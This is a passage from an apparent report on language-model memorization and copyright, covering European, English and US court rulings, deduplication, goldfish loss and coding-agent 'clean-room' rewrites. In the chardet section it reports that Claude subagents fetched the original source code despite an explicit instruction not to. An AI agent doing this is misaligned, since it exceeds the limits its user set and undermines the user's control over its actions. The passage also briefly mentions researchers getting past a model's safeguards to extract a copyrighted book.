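- The lyrics determine where the stressed syllables fall, but the same words could go with a completely different tune.
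- The outputs had the melodies of the originals, so the melodies must have come from the model.
- Entering the same prompt many times does not push the model towards a result, because the weights and the probabilities stay the same.

With chance and steering excluded, the court held that one matching output per work was enough, and it declined to appoint an expert.

The point about repetition is correct but incomplete. Sampling more often makes a rare output more likely to turn up without changing its probability on each attempt, as in the calculations of Hayes and colleagues, but it also makes a coincidental match more likely. One success in 176 attempts is a rate of about 0.6%, above the 0.1% that Cooper and colleagues required for a passage in their books study. The inference holds only if a model that had never processed the song would produce something equally close much less often than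 once in 176 tries. That seems a safe assumption for a full melody and less safe for a short, catchy refrain. GEMA could have tested it by entering the lyrics of songs released after training, equally often, and counting the matches. The court ruled without such a control, partly because Suno had offered no other explanation for the likeness.

The way Suno prepared its training data also supports the court's conclusion. Suno bundled each recording with its title, genre and lyrics, so GEMA's prompts resembled the labels attached to the songs. They probably worked much like the 50-token prefix in a test on text.

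The court relied on the right under EU law to control reproduction "in any form". It compared the weights to a JPEG file, which scatters the information about a picture, and to an MP3 file, which leaves out what listeners can't hear. In the OpenAI case it had described the lyrics as taken over "completely", but in the Suno case it was enough that the weights had taken over part of the content itself rather than general patterns. A developer whose model passes every near-verbatim test could still hold a copy in this sense.

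### What memorization does to the training exception

An EU copyright exception for text and data mining lets companies copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them. The think tank Open Future, in *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), read the first Munich judgment as confirming that this exception covers AI training, provided the training doesn't lead to memorization.

The Suno judgment was stricter. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies made while assembling training data, but not the works retained in the weights. It added that if current technology cannot prevent memorization, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works. It also found that Suno had no lawful access to the recordings because the company had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to obtain them.

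Under the Munich court's approach, the decisive claim for a developer is that the weights hold no copy, and the provider bears the entire risk of memorization. The evidence is weakest for this claim because extraction tests give only lower bounds on memorization. If the stricter reading survived an appeal, a developer might find it easier to keep protected works out of training, or pay for them, than to prove that the model had retained nothing.

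According to Conventus Law, the court found that Suno directly infringed by offering the model because the model had both memorized the works and reproduced them in response to open-ended prompts. On this reading, if copies appeared only when users steered the model towards them, a court would have to assess the provider as an intermediary, which is a harder case to make. A request to continue a novel word for word, as in the experiments of Ahmed and colleagues, would probably count as steering. The judgment was not final when the court gave it, and *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, published by a journalists' union branch in The Freelance on 7 September 2026, reported that Suno could still appeal.

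### The English ruling

Judge Joanna Smith of the English High Court had reached the opposite result in November 2025, in a suit by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. She held that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures, because its weights were the product of patterns learned in training, and that copying during training did not make the model a copy.

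The Freelance says that the Suno ruling directly contradicts this. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* is more careful and points out that the courts had different evidence. The English judgment starts from the finding that Stable Diffusion did not store or reproduce Getty's images, whereas GEMA had outputs that matched its songs. So part of the disagreement is about facts, and an English judge shown a model's near-complete reproduction of Harry Potter would face a different question.

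The rulings still differ on the law. The English judge treated learned patterns and copies as alternatives, while the Munich court held that a work fixed in probability values is also a copy. Both rulings depended on what the weights contained, and Stability won because the English court accepted that its weights held none of the pictures.

### The American cases

US courts have so far decided cases about training and about outputs. No US court has yet ruled on whether a model is a copy of works it has memorized, according to Lemley and Cooper (2026) in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, who count more than a hundred pending suits over generative AI. Some early plaintiffs argued that a model infringes simply because the developer trained it on their works, but judges generally rejected this argument.

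In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that training language models on books could be fair use, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. As Ahmed and colleagues note, neither group of authors had shown that the model could output copies of their own books. The judge in *Bartz* said that with infringing outputs the "Authors would have a different case". Evidence of copying may also have been hard to get. Llama 3.1 70B had hardly memorized Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, for example, so even a thorough test of that model would have given him little to show.

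The Munich court distinguished both cases on this point when it considered Suno's training in the United States. It applied US law, rejected fair use and stressed that the model had reproduced the songs. It left open whether the weights are a copy under US law.

Whether copied output helps a plaintiff also depends on the statute. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code. Their complaint gave examples of Copilot reproducing their code "essentially verbatim" without its copyright notice and licence terms. They relied on section 1202(b) of the US copyright statute, which forbids removing or altering such information. A federal appeals court affirmed the dismissal of this claim on 16 September, in an opinion by Judge Miller (2026), *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*. The court reasoned that Copilot does not remove the notice from an existing copy,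 because it creates a new work that never had one.

The court did not rule on ordinary copyright infringement, and it accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code. Developers therefore can't treat the ruling as a finding that Copilot doesn't copy. The ruling did not depend on any of the three claims, since the outcome would have been the same even if every example of copied code were genuine.

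Two weeks later a different appeals court decided a case in which the reason for the training mattered most. Markus Brinsa recounts in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026) that ROSS Intelligence had trained a legal research system on material that included 2,243 Westlaw headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters adds to court decisions. The system was meant to compete with Westlaw, and the court held that the training was not fair use. The useful claim for a developer in ROSS's position would have been that its system never had access to the headnotes.

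### When are weights a copy?

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue in their essay that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it, even if the surrounding system never outputs the text. On this view, the guarantee that matters is that the weights don't contain the work, and filters can't provide it.

Lemley and Cooper (Cooper also co-wrote that essay and several of the extraction studies) say copyright law has never had to decide whether stored information that might or might not produce a work is itself a copy of it. They expect US courts to take a functional approach and find a copy in a model only if it is "straightforward to extract" the work. They call this unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley has represented defendants in several of these cases, including *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, and says he had no clients as of July 2026.

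Under this test, the first Harry Potter book is very likely in Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote out nearly all of it from a few opening words. *Sandman Slim* very likely isn't. It is harder to say whether *1984* is in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the researchers had to get past safeguards first. If a court looked at the whole service, the same weights could count as a copy once a company published them but not while it kept them behind good filters, because the court would be ruling on the weights using evidence about outputs.

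Some European scholars doubt that the weights can be a copy. Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* asks whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive should count as reproduction. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on an intellectual property blog, argues that language models store statistical relationships, not word-for-word copies. If courts accept this, a developer has to worry only about access and outputs.

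Models do store patterns, but the same argument seems to imply that an MP3 file contains no copy of a song, since the file stores numbers rather than sound. The test should be whether a model's weights determine a particular work. Measurements show that they do for a few works, including Harry Potter, but not for most.

According to the law firm William Fry, Google argued in the Like Company case that Gemini does not store or retrieve copies of articles. When a judge at the EU court pressed Google's lawyer on the risk, he acknowledged that statistical systems cannot completely rule out reproducing existing text. Hong of Courthouse News also reports him saying that nothing showed the model had reproduced specific articles. That claim is narrower and easier to defend. A claim that Gemini stores no copies of anything would be hard to reconcile with the three quarters of a novel that Gemini 2.5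 Pro output for $2.44.

The EU court may not soon settle whether a model can be a copy of the works it was trained on. On 3 November 2026, the court's adviser in the case recommended in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that the judges decline to answer the two questions about training. He found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he does not regard training as an "online use" of press publications, which is what the publishers' right covers. He still discussed training and the trained model, but reserved the right to refine his views on such hypothetical matters in later cases. The opinion doesn't bind the court. If the judges follow his advice, they will rule only on what a chatbot does with articles it has just retrieved.

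## Training experiments on deduplication and other ways to reduce memorization

In the Suno case, the Munich court said that models are more likely to retain works that appear often in the training data. Developers can address this before training by removing repeated text, a step called deduplication. It takes far fewer resources than differential privacy and does not require anyone to decide which works are protected, but the evidence for it comes from experiments rather than a proof.

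### How deduplication works

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, described two methods that developers still use. The first finds passages that match exactly:

1. Join all the documents into one long sequence.
2. List every position in the sequence, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there.
3. Go through the list once. Repeated passages now sit next to each other, so neighbours that share at least 50 tokens are duplicates.
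4. Delete the shared passage from all but one of the documents.

For the word "banana", the sorted list of suffixes is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". The repeated "ana" shows up because two neighbouring entries begin with it.

The second method, MinHash, finds documents that are nearly the same. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of, for example, five words. The similarity of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take too long, so the program reduces each one to a short signature. It uses many different scrambling functions, each of which turns every run into a number, and keeps the smallest number from each function. The share of signature entries on which two documents agree estimates their similarity. The program then groups documents above a threshold,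 often 0.8, and keeps one from each group. *SEDD* (Son, Kim and Lee, 2026) processed 1.2 trillion tokens with a version of this method in three hours on 32 graphics processors.

Suppose two websites carry the same 130-word plot summary, except that the second site has changed three evenly spaced words. Each version contains 126 runs of five words. Each changed word alters the five runs that include it, so 15 runs differ and 111 are the same. The similarity is 111 / 141, or 0.787, so a program with a threshold of 0.8 keeps both versions. The exact method also keeps both, because the longest unchanged stretch is 32 words, or about 43 tokens.

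Lee and colleagues' version of MinHash would probably catch this pair. It uses the signatures only to pick likely matches and then counts the edits, and three edits in 130 words leave the texts 98% alike. But if each summary sits inside an otherwise different 1,000-word page, the pages share only 111 of 1,881 runs, a similarity of 0.06, so neither method removes either page.

### What the first experiments found

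Lee and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 billion weights on C4, a collection of 360 million web documents. Although C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, a 61-word sentence about wedding decorations still occurred 61,036 times. One model trained on the original collection, and the other two each trained on a version deduplicated by a different method. Each model then wrote 100,000 texts without a prompt, and the researchers counted the tokens that were part of a 50-token string copied from the training data.

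| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Exact duplicates removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

This is the source of the often-repeated claim that deduplication cuts copying about tenfold. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted text as well as the original model or better. However, when prompted with the opening of a document that had duplicates in the original collection, they still copied the continuation more often than they did for other documents.

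Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. In their tests, a model trained on deduplicated data produced about one-twentieth as much training text.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) also examined the effect of model size in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. In a sample that deliberately included many repeated sequences, a tenfold larger model reproduced 19 percentage points more of them. Better guessing alone doesn't explain this, because a model with 1.3 billion weights completed about 40% of the sequences, while a similar-sized model trained on other data completed about 6%.

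They also tested the models that Lee's team had trained. For sequences that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original C4, exact deduplication lowered the share memorized from 3.6% to 1.2%. For sequences that occurred more than about 100 times, it didn't help. The researchers suspect that any deduplication method fast enough for a dataset this large misses some variants of a text, and that heavily copied texts have the most variants. Deduplication may therefore do little to protect famous works, which are often copied many times.

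These studies relied on repetitions already in web data, and repeated texts can differ from other texts in more than their number of copies. In one family of models, Carlini and colleagues found that sequences with 138 to 158 copies were easier to memorize than sequences with 159 to 196. Many of the sequences with fewer copies were mostly blank space.

### Inserting texts at random

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing how often each text would occur. They took book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts, removed matching documents from a large web collection, and then inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because the number was random, differences in memorization between the groups must come from the repetition. The inserted texts made up at most 0.08% of the training data.

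The main models had 1 billion or 8 billion weights and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The larger models needed fewer copies of a text to memorize it. For a given number of copies, models that trained on more data memorized less, so Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger collection. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) reports the same two effects in much smaller models.

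Dilution works in the experiment because the number of copies stays fixed. A developer who collects five times as much of the web will usually also collect more copies of a popular novel. Even the larger Hubble collection is much smaller than the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.

Memorization also depended on when the inserted texts appeared in training. When they appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more than if they had been spread throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest putting sensitive text early. However, developers can do this only for works they have already identified, and a text that a model seems to have forgotten can resurface later in training even if the model doesn't see it again.

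The amount of repetition that appeared harmful depended on the measurement. With four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller collection gave the passage a measurably higher probability, but exact reproduction did not increase until there were 16 copies. A developer testing only for exact reproduction could therefore truthfully report that four copies caused no detectable rise in copying, even though they had affected the model.

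The researchers expected passages from popular out-of-copyright books to be easier to memorize, because people write about those books online. The smaller model showed no difference and the larger one only a slight difference. This suggests that a famous book is at risk of being memorized mainly because its text has been copied so often, not because people discuss it.

A separate experiment replaced the repeated biographies with different paraphrases of each. The models still learned the personal details. At high repetition, the larger model recalled them from a name alone better when trained on paraphrases than on exact copies. Paraphrasing might therefore suit a developer who wants a model to learn facts without one author's wording, but it would make the privacy problem worse.

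### Copies with small changes

The plot-summary example matters only if a model memorizes from such altered copies. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much models do so. They continued training four small models, including Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, on data containing artificial 100-token passages and altered versions of them. Using membership inference, a statistical test for whether a text was in the training data, they calculated how many exact copies would have made each passage equally easy to detect. An altered copy equivalent to half an exact copy scores 0.5.

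| Change to the copy | Effect compared with an exact copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 10% of token pairs put in the opposite order | 0.53 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrase written by another model | 0.13–0.34 |

The 0.8 in the paper's summary is therefore the top of a range. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) gives 60–80% for copies with a tenth of their text changed, and copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced are at the lower end of that range.

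Wording mattered much more than meaning. Replacing ten tokens with plausible alternatives gave 0.65, and replacing them with random ones still gave 0.54. Paraphrases increased memorization mostly to the extent that they reused the original words.

Altered copies are also common. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token collection whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They picked sequences that had about 1,000 exact copies. Each also had roughly 4,000 altered copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Deleting everything that shared 50 consecutive tokens with the original still left about 2,500 altered copies within 20 edits. These numbers are estimates scaled up from a scan of 5% of the collection. They apply to heavily repeated text, so an ordinary novel may have few altered copies or none.

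*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), an earlier paper by the same team, found that replacing four evenly spaced tokens in a 100-token passage can be enough to get past a 50-token deduplication filter. With ten copies of a passage, altering each in four places lowered the detection score only from 0.90 to 0.87. A single copy scored 0.59, and guessing scores 0.5.

The researchers also found that altered copies raised approximate extraction by a similar amount. They haven't tested large models trained from scratch, where the balance between wording and meaning might differ.

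### Translations and larger models

A translation shares almost no tokens with the original, so deduplication doesn't catch it, but it may still act as a duplicate in training a capable model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the weight updates that a document and its translation would cause in training, using 1,000 English documents and their Chinese, French and German translations. In weak models, the two updates were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English documents, but they pointed in increasingly similar directions in stronger models. A dataset with no duplicates for a small model may therefore contain many for a large one.

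The researchers didn't test whether models copy more as a result, and their own training runs used exact repeats in place of translations. A model could learn the same facts from both versions without learning either wording, which would fit the finding that small models memorize mainly through shared words. But translations of a novel also share its characters and plot, so each one could make it easier for a model to write something substantially similar to the book.

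Developers also have a commercial reason to remove duplicates, because repeated data can make models worse. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which repeated documents made up 10% of the training tokens and the number of repeats varied. At the worst setting, roughly 100 to 150 repeats, the largest model did only as well as one trained without repeats and with two-thirds as much computing. Repeating a tiny set of documents very many times generally did less damage. Famous books are repeated in this way, so a developer who removes duplicates only to improve quality has little reason to look for the copies that matter most to the books' authors.

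### Why this does not produce a golden dataset

A golden dataset cannot contain more than one item that stems from the same protected work. Even perfect deduplication can leave several items that stem from the same work, because it compares texts with each other and not with the works they come from.

Deduplication can leave protected text in the training data. If a fan site posts a novel with one chapter on each of 40 pages, all 40 stay because no page duplicates another. A hundred otherwise different reviews may quote the same 30-word sentence, which is too short for a 50-token filter to catch, and MinHash keeps the reviews because they are not near-duplicates. The passages of *Beloved* that several companies' models had memorized were probably quotations of this kind, though longer. Translations, screenplays and parodies also stay, because they carry over the protected expression in new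 words.

A lower threshold would catch more quotations. Shilov and colleagues mention 20 tokens, but warn that aggressive filtering can remove valuable text and leave documents incoherent. Such filtering also removes harmless text, such as standard licence terms. Lee and colleagues point out that credit lines are often repeated too, so deduplication may delete an author's name but keep the text.

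### The goldfish loss

A developer can instead keep the data and change what the model learns from it. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed leaving some tokens out of the *loss*, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the goldfish loss is

L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

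Gᵢ is 1 for a token included in the training loss and 0 for a skipped token, and |G| is the number of included tokens. The model still reads skipped tokens as context for later ones, but it is never trained to predict them. When the finished model starts to reproduce the text, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess usually makes its output diverge from the original.

The gaps must fall in the same places every time, since otherwise a second copy of the text would teach the model what the first copy left out. Whether training skips a position therefore depends on the 13 tokens before it, which give the same result wherever they appear. With a much shorter context, the model might not learn some ordinary phrases. With seven tokens, for example, it might never learn to put "Power" at the end of "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power".

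Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a calculation. If a model has memorized a passage and gives each next token a probability of 0.999, it will reproduce 256 tokens correctly 77% of the time. If training skipped a third of the tokens and the model guesses those with probability 0.95, the rate falls to about 1%. For a 16-token passage, the rate falls only from 98% to 75%, so the method does little to prevent short quotations. It also does little where the skipped words are easy to guess.

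"Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!" describes an experiment designed to cause memorization, in which a 7-billion-weight model was trained 100 times over on 100 Wikipedia articles. With the ordinary loss, the model memorized 84 of them word for word. With the goldfish loss, which skipped a quarter of the tokens, it memorized none. In a more typical training run, 2,000 Wikipedia passages, each repeated 50 times, were mixed into 20 billion tokens. Models trained with the goldfish loss then reproduced about as much of the passages as a model that had never trained on them. Scores on standard tests barely changed, though a model that skips a quarter of its tokens must train on about a third more tokens to learn from the same number.

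In the 100-article experiment, the goldfish model still reproduced scattered fragments about twice as long as those from a model that had never trained on the articles. Membership inference worked almost as well as before, so the weights still hold information about the text. Altered copies are another problem. If one word changes, training decides anew whether to skip each of the next 13 tokens, so a token skipped in one copy may count in another. From many slightly different copies, the model could learn most of a passage. Hans and colleagues recommend standardizing details such as spaces and dashes first, but this doesn't help with changed words.

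### Goldfish loss in the Apertus models

The technical report *Apertus* (2025) describes a large training run that used the goldfish loss throughout, for a family of open Swiss models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Training skipped about 0.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, or 2%, compared with a quarter or a third in the original experiments.

With so few gaps, more than a third of all 50-token passages would contain none. Under Hans and colleagues' assumptions, a model would reproduce a memorized 256-token passage correctly about 60% of the time. The real figure should be much lower wherever a gap falls on a name or an unusual word, which is hard to guess. The Apertus team also used the previous 50 tokens, not 13, to determine where each gap falls, so one changed word can move the gaps in the next 50 positions.

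To measure the effect, the developers inserted out-of-copyright book passages into the training data between 1 and 128 times. In trial models with 1 to 8 billion weights, the goldfish loss kept recall of them low, though it rose slightly in the largest model at the highest repetition. In the main run, the developers stopped inserting passages after 12 trillion tokens, leaving none in the final 3 trillion. Hubble's results suggest that a model partly forgets text it stops seeing, so low recall in the finished model could be partly due to forgetting. A novel that the developers didn't insert might keep appearing in the data until the end of training, which would give the model less chance to forget it.

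### From averages to a named work

When researchers insert texts into the training data at random, they can estimate with some confidence how repetition, order or a changed loss affected memorization on average. These averages don't show the effect on any particular book, so an author who asks about one needs a different kind of evidence.

Individual texts vary greatly in how readily models memorize them. Carlini and colleagues found that a 6-billion-weight model had memorized some sequences that were rare in its training data, but not others that appeared thousands of times. A developer could count the copies of a novel and look up the average memorization rate for that number, but the novel might be an exception. The count would also be uncertain, because it would have to include altered copies and quotations that the filters missed.

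A model can also do well on test passages and still reproduce many others. Suppose a developer inserts 500 passages and the model reproduces none. At 95% confidence, the true rate for similar passages could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 1,200 books in a collection of 200,000. That estimate holds only if the books resemble the test passages in length, style and number of copies, and famous books don't. Differential privacy gives a limit for every training item, including untested ones, but deduplication and the goldfish loss give no limit for any item.

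## Models and coding agents kept away from the works

Deduplication and the goldfish loss limit what a model retains from a work it trains on. A clean room instead keeps the work away from whoever builds the product. Programmers now say they have done this with coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit programs over many steps with little supervision.

### Rewriting programs with an agent

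In October 2026 a free set of programs called ArtCraft drew wide attention because it imitates seven Adobe applications, including Photoshop. According to *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026), the developer Brandon Thomas reportedly used Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released about two weeks earlier. The project describes its programs as clean-room reimplementations, based on public documents such as Adobe's specification of the PSD file format and on observing how Adobe's software behaves.

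InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that Thomas projected roughly 100% parity with Adobe within a month, then conceded on Hacker News that the programs were not "anywhere close to ready". According to the project's roadmap, they are 45% of the way to being usable for real work.

ArtCraft's product page, *PhotoCraft*, states that 134 of 135 real-world test files are byte-for-byte identical after the program opens and saves them. That is good evidence that the program follows the file format, but it doesn't show how the code was written. The page also promises menus, shortcuts and panels that Photoshop users already know. Anyone can copy those from the screen, so keeping Adobe's source code out of the project gives no protection against a claim over the interface. Guadamuz notes that nobody outside the project yet knows how much of the code Claude generated,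 or whether the clean-room claim would survive scrutiny.

The claim is at least plausible, because Adobe keeps its current source code secret and Claude probably never trained on it. Public code is a harder case. The best-documented example is chardet, a Python library that guesses a file's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim published it in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. In early March 2026 the maintainer, Dan Blanchard, released a complete rewrite, which Claude had written in five days, under the much more permissive MIT licence.

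Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the original. Blanchard conceded that the separation of a real clean room "did not exist here", as Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, quotes him. His defence was that a clean room is only a means of getting independent code, and that he could measure the independence directly. He later published a log of what old material had reached Claude while it worked:

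| Date | Old material | How it reached Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February | None; Blanchard blocked two attempts to browse the old code | A subagent (a helper that Claude starts) tried on its own |
| 25 February | Three files of encoding data and training tools, almost all his own work | Blanchard told Claude to read them |
| 26 February | Function names and parameters | Claude looked them up for a speed comparison he had requested |
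| 27 February | The whole of a 567-line file that coordinated detection | Subagents fetched it without being told to |

The new detection engine was already finished by 27 February, which limits the damage. But Blanchard had explicitly told Claude not to look at the old code, and the subagents did so anyway. An instruction is therefore a poor safeguard. Running the agent on a machine with no copy of the old program and no internet access would have been a much better one.

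Blanchard also worked on both sides of the clean-room wall. In the usual procedure, as the licensing lawyer Heather Meeker describes it in *AI Could Be Your Next Team for Clean Room Development*, the team that wrote the specification may confirm that it is accurate but may not suggest bug fixes, since a fix could carry over the original code. Blanchard, who had maintained chardet for more than twelve years, wrote the requirements and then reviewed and tested every piece of the result.

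### Would the model repeat its source?

Blocking an agent's access to the original files doesn't remove anything the model learned from them in training. Claude could describe chardet's internal design in detail without opening a file. Its description left out several components, got one formula wrong and invented names for three states that have no names in the code. Blanchard takes these errors as evidence that the model can't reliably reconstruct the source, but asking for a description is a weak test. An extraction test would give the model the opening lines of an old file and compare its continuation with the real one.

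Meeker argues that this exposure needn't matter. If a developer has trained a model on enough inputs, she writes, "it should not parrot any one input". This is probably right for most code, just as few long passages of most books can be extracted from models. But the amount of other training data matters less than the number of copies of the work itself, and popular libraries have many copies. Programmers bundle these libraries into other projects, and each release is nearly a copy of the one before. By Blanchard's measurements, successive versions of chardet were mostly between 81% and 99% alike. So Meeker's argument is weakest for famous programs, which are the ones people most want to replace.

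She accepts part of this. For a proprietary target, she suggests using AI to write the new code, because models have mostly not trained on proprietary code. For an open-source target, she finds it more interesting to have AI write the specification. ArtCraft's use of an agent fits this advice, but chardet's does not.

Meeker still defended the chardet rewrite in *The Chardet Controversy*. She points out that nobody can keep a programmer entirely away from public code, and she thinks it helps to put a "neutral actor", the AI, between the two sides. But Claude was not neutral in the relevant sense, because it had trained on the old program too. A model can sometimes write out pages of source code it trained on, which a human programmer who read the code years ago can seldom do.

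Models' answers about themselves don't settle the matter either way. When Guadamuz asked Claude Opus 5.5 about its abilities, the reply included the sensible caveat that it can't always tell whether its code resembles its training data. A reassuring answer would have been worth very little, since a model has no record of its training set to check.

### What evidence would decide

Pilgrim's objection establishes access, which a court would probably assume anyway, as the judges did in the Altai case. The dispute then depends on how similar the new version is to the old ones. Richard Fontana, one of the lawyers who drafted version 3 of the LGPL, said that as far as he knew, nobody had identified protected material from the old versions in the new one.

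Blanchard compared versions 6 and 7 using JPlag, a program that universities use to detect plagiarism in code and that ignores variable names and formatting. The average similarity was 0.04% and the maximum was 1.30%. The three matches totalled 47 tokens and consisted of import statements, the set-up of a command-line tool and a list of language codes that happened to resemble something unrelated.

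The maximum is more useful than the average. Between versions 5.2 and 6 the average was also low, at 3.3%, because Blanchard had added a great deal of new material. But the maximum was 80%, because the old detection code was still there, and he regards version 6 as a derivative work. Modest editing can also lower such scores a lot. Version 3.0 mainly tidied up naming conventions and added some features, yet JPlag's average similarity between it and version 2.3 was only 37%, while another tool, Copydetect, still gave 72%. A score near 1% is much lower, so the evidence against literal copying is strong. The evidence is weaker on whether the program's structure survived, which is also part of the test in Altai. On structure, Blanchard relies on his own comparison of the two designs, which do look very different.

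The evidence lacks a control like the one in NEC. Blanchard compared his design with encoding detectors from Mozilla, Google and IBM and found that they use the same core techniques, but he didn't measure how similar independently written code would be. A better control would give the same agent a specification of a library that appeared after its training ended, then measure how similar its code is to that library. If rewrites of older libraries were clearly more similar to their originals, the training data would be the likely reason. Anthropic's training records and a complete log of the agent's working files would settle the narrower claim of no access.

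Somebody must also review the code. Willison (2026) quotes the developer of the image editor Paint.NET, who says he can't possibly review the 180,000 lines of a "clean-room" replacement that Claude wrote for Microsoft's Direct2D graphics library. In a project like that, nobody does the monitor's job. Automated comparison could do some of it, but only for someone who has the original source code.

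### Training on openly licensed text

A model can join the clean team for a work only if it was not trained on that work. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes an attempt to build a dataset that meets this condition for nearly all protected works. The dataset contains about eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all of it either out of copyright or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. It includes research papers, government documents, court decisions, program code, old books, wikis and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos.

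They then trained two 7-billion-weight models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Both performed comparably to the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing. The loss in performance was much smaller than VaultGemma's from private training, though the comparison is rough because Comma has seven times as many weights.

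The dataset limits this approach. At about four bytes per token, it holds roughly 2 trillion tokens before filtering. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion, so a developer training a similar model would have to repeat the whole dataset about eight times, which encourages memorization and can lower quality. The dataset also lacks most of the novels and news reports published recently, along with any information found only in them.

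Protected text still gets in, by several routes:

- **Wrong labels.** Somebody other than the owner may post a work online under a licence that they had no right to grant. Kandpal and colleagues call this licence laundering, and dropped several popular collections because they couldn't trust the labels.
- **Licences on collections.** The licence on a large web dataset may cover only the compilation. The authors of the individual pages keep their rights.
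- **Pages with mixed content.** A page may carry a Creative Commons notice that applies only to a photograph. The team searched 52 snapshots of the web for such notices, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand.
- **Quotation.** A public-domain government report may quote a book that is still in copyright.

Court opinions can quote copyrighted works. When the Supreme Court ruled in 1994 on 2 Live Crew's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", it printed the lyrics of both songs in the appendices to its opinion. A model trained on American case law has probably processed both sets of lyrics. Checking licences document by document would not catch the lyrics, because the opinion is correctly labelled as a public document.

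Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that some unlicensed text may remain in the Common Pile. A developer who trains on the dataset can therefore truthfully say that its creators excluded the unlicensed works they could identify. To claim that the model had no access to a particular song, the developer would need to search the dataset for that song.

Copying openly licensed work can still breach the licence, because many open licences require credit to the author. Comma could reproduce code without its notices, as Copilot allegedly did.

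### Modules that an owner can withdraw

Some owners would let a developer use their data on condition that they could later take it back. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed a model for this purpose. It is a *mixture of experts*, a network in which several alternative modules exist for the same layer, and a small component called the router chooses which of them process each token. Ordinarily a developer trains all the modules together. In FlexOlmo each owner trains one separately:

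1. The developer trains a base model on public data and gives every owner a copy.
2. The owner freezes that copy and adds a second set of modules, which start out identical to the base model's.
3. The owner trains only the new modules on the private data, together with a short list of numbers that tells the router what kind of text they suit.
4. The developer puts everyone's modules into one model. To withdraw, an owner has the developer delete their modules and their entry in the router.

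The data never leaves its owner. The largest version has 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion are active at a time. Shi and colleagues tested it with seven datasets that stood in for private collections, including news, creative writing, code and Reddit posts. Over 31 tasks it scored on average 41% better, in relative terms, than the base model alone. It also beat a standard mixture of experts with the same training budget and no restrictions on data.

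Exact deletion makes this design attractive for copyright. No module depends on another owner's data, so withdrawing one owner's module leaves the model the developer would have had if that owner had never taken part. This is the safe model that near access-freeness (NAF) requires for each work, and the developer gets it without a new training run.

Removal is no longer exact if the developer takes an optional step that Shi and colleagues describe, which improves the router after the modules are combined by using public text that resembles each owner's data. This step adjusts the other owners' router entries while the withdrawn module is present, so the developer would have to repeat it after every withdrawal. A bigger limit is that withdrawing a dataset doesn't remove copies of its works from other datasets. If a publisher withdraws its novels, passages that people quoted on Reddit stay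 in the Reddit module. The base model has the same weakness because it trained on ordinary web pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to take out news and creative writing, but they did not check licences page by page. A FlexOlmo built on the Common Pile would have a better claim to have been kept away from unlicensed works.

### Anchoring a strong model to a safe one

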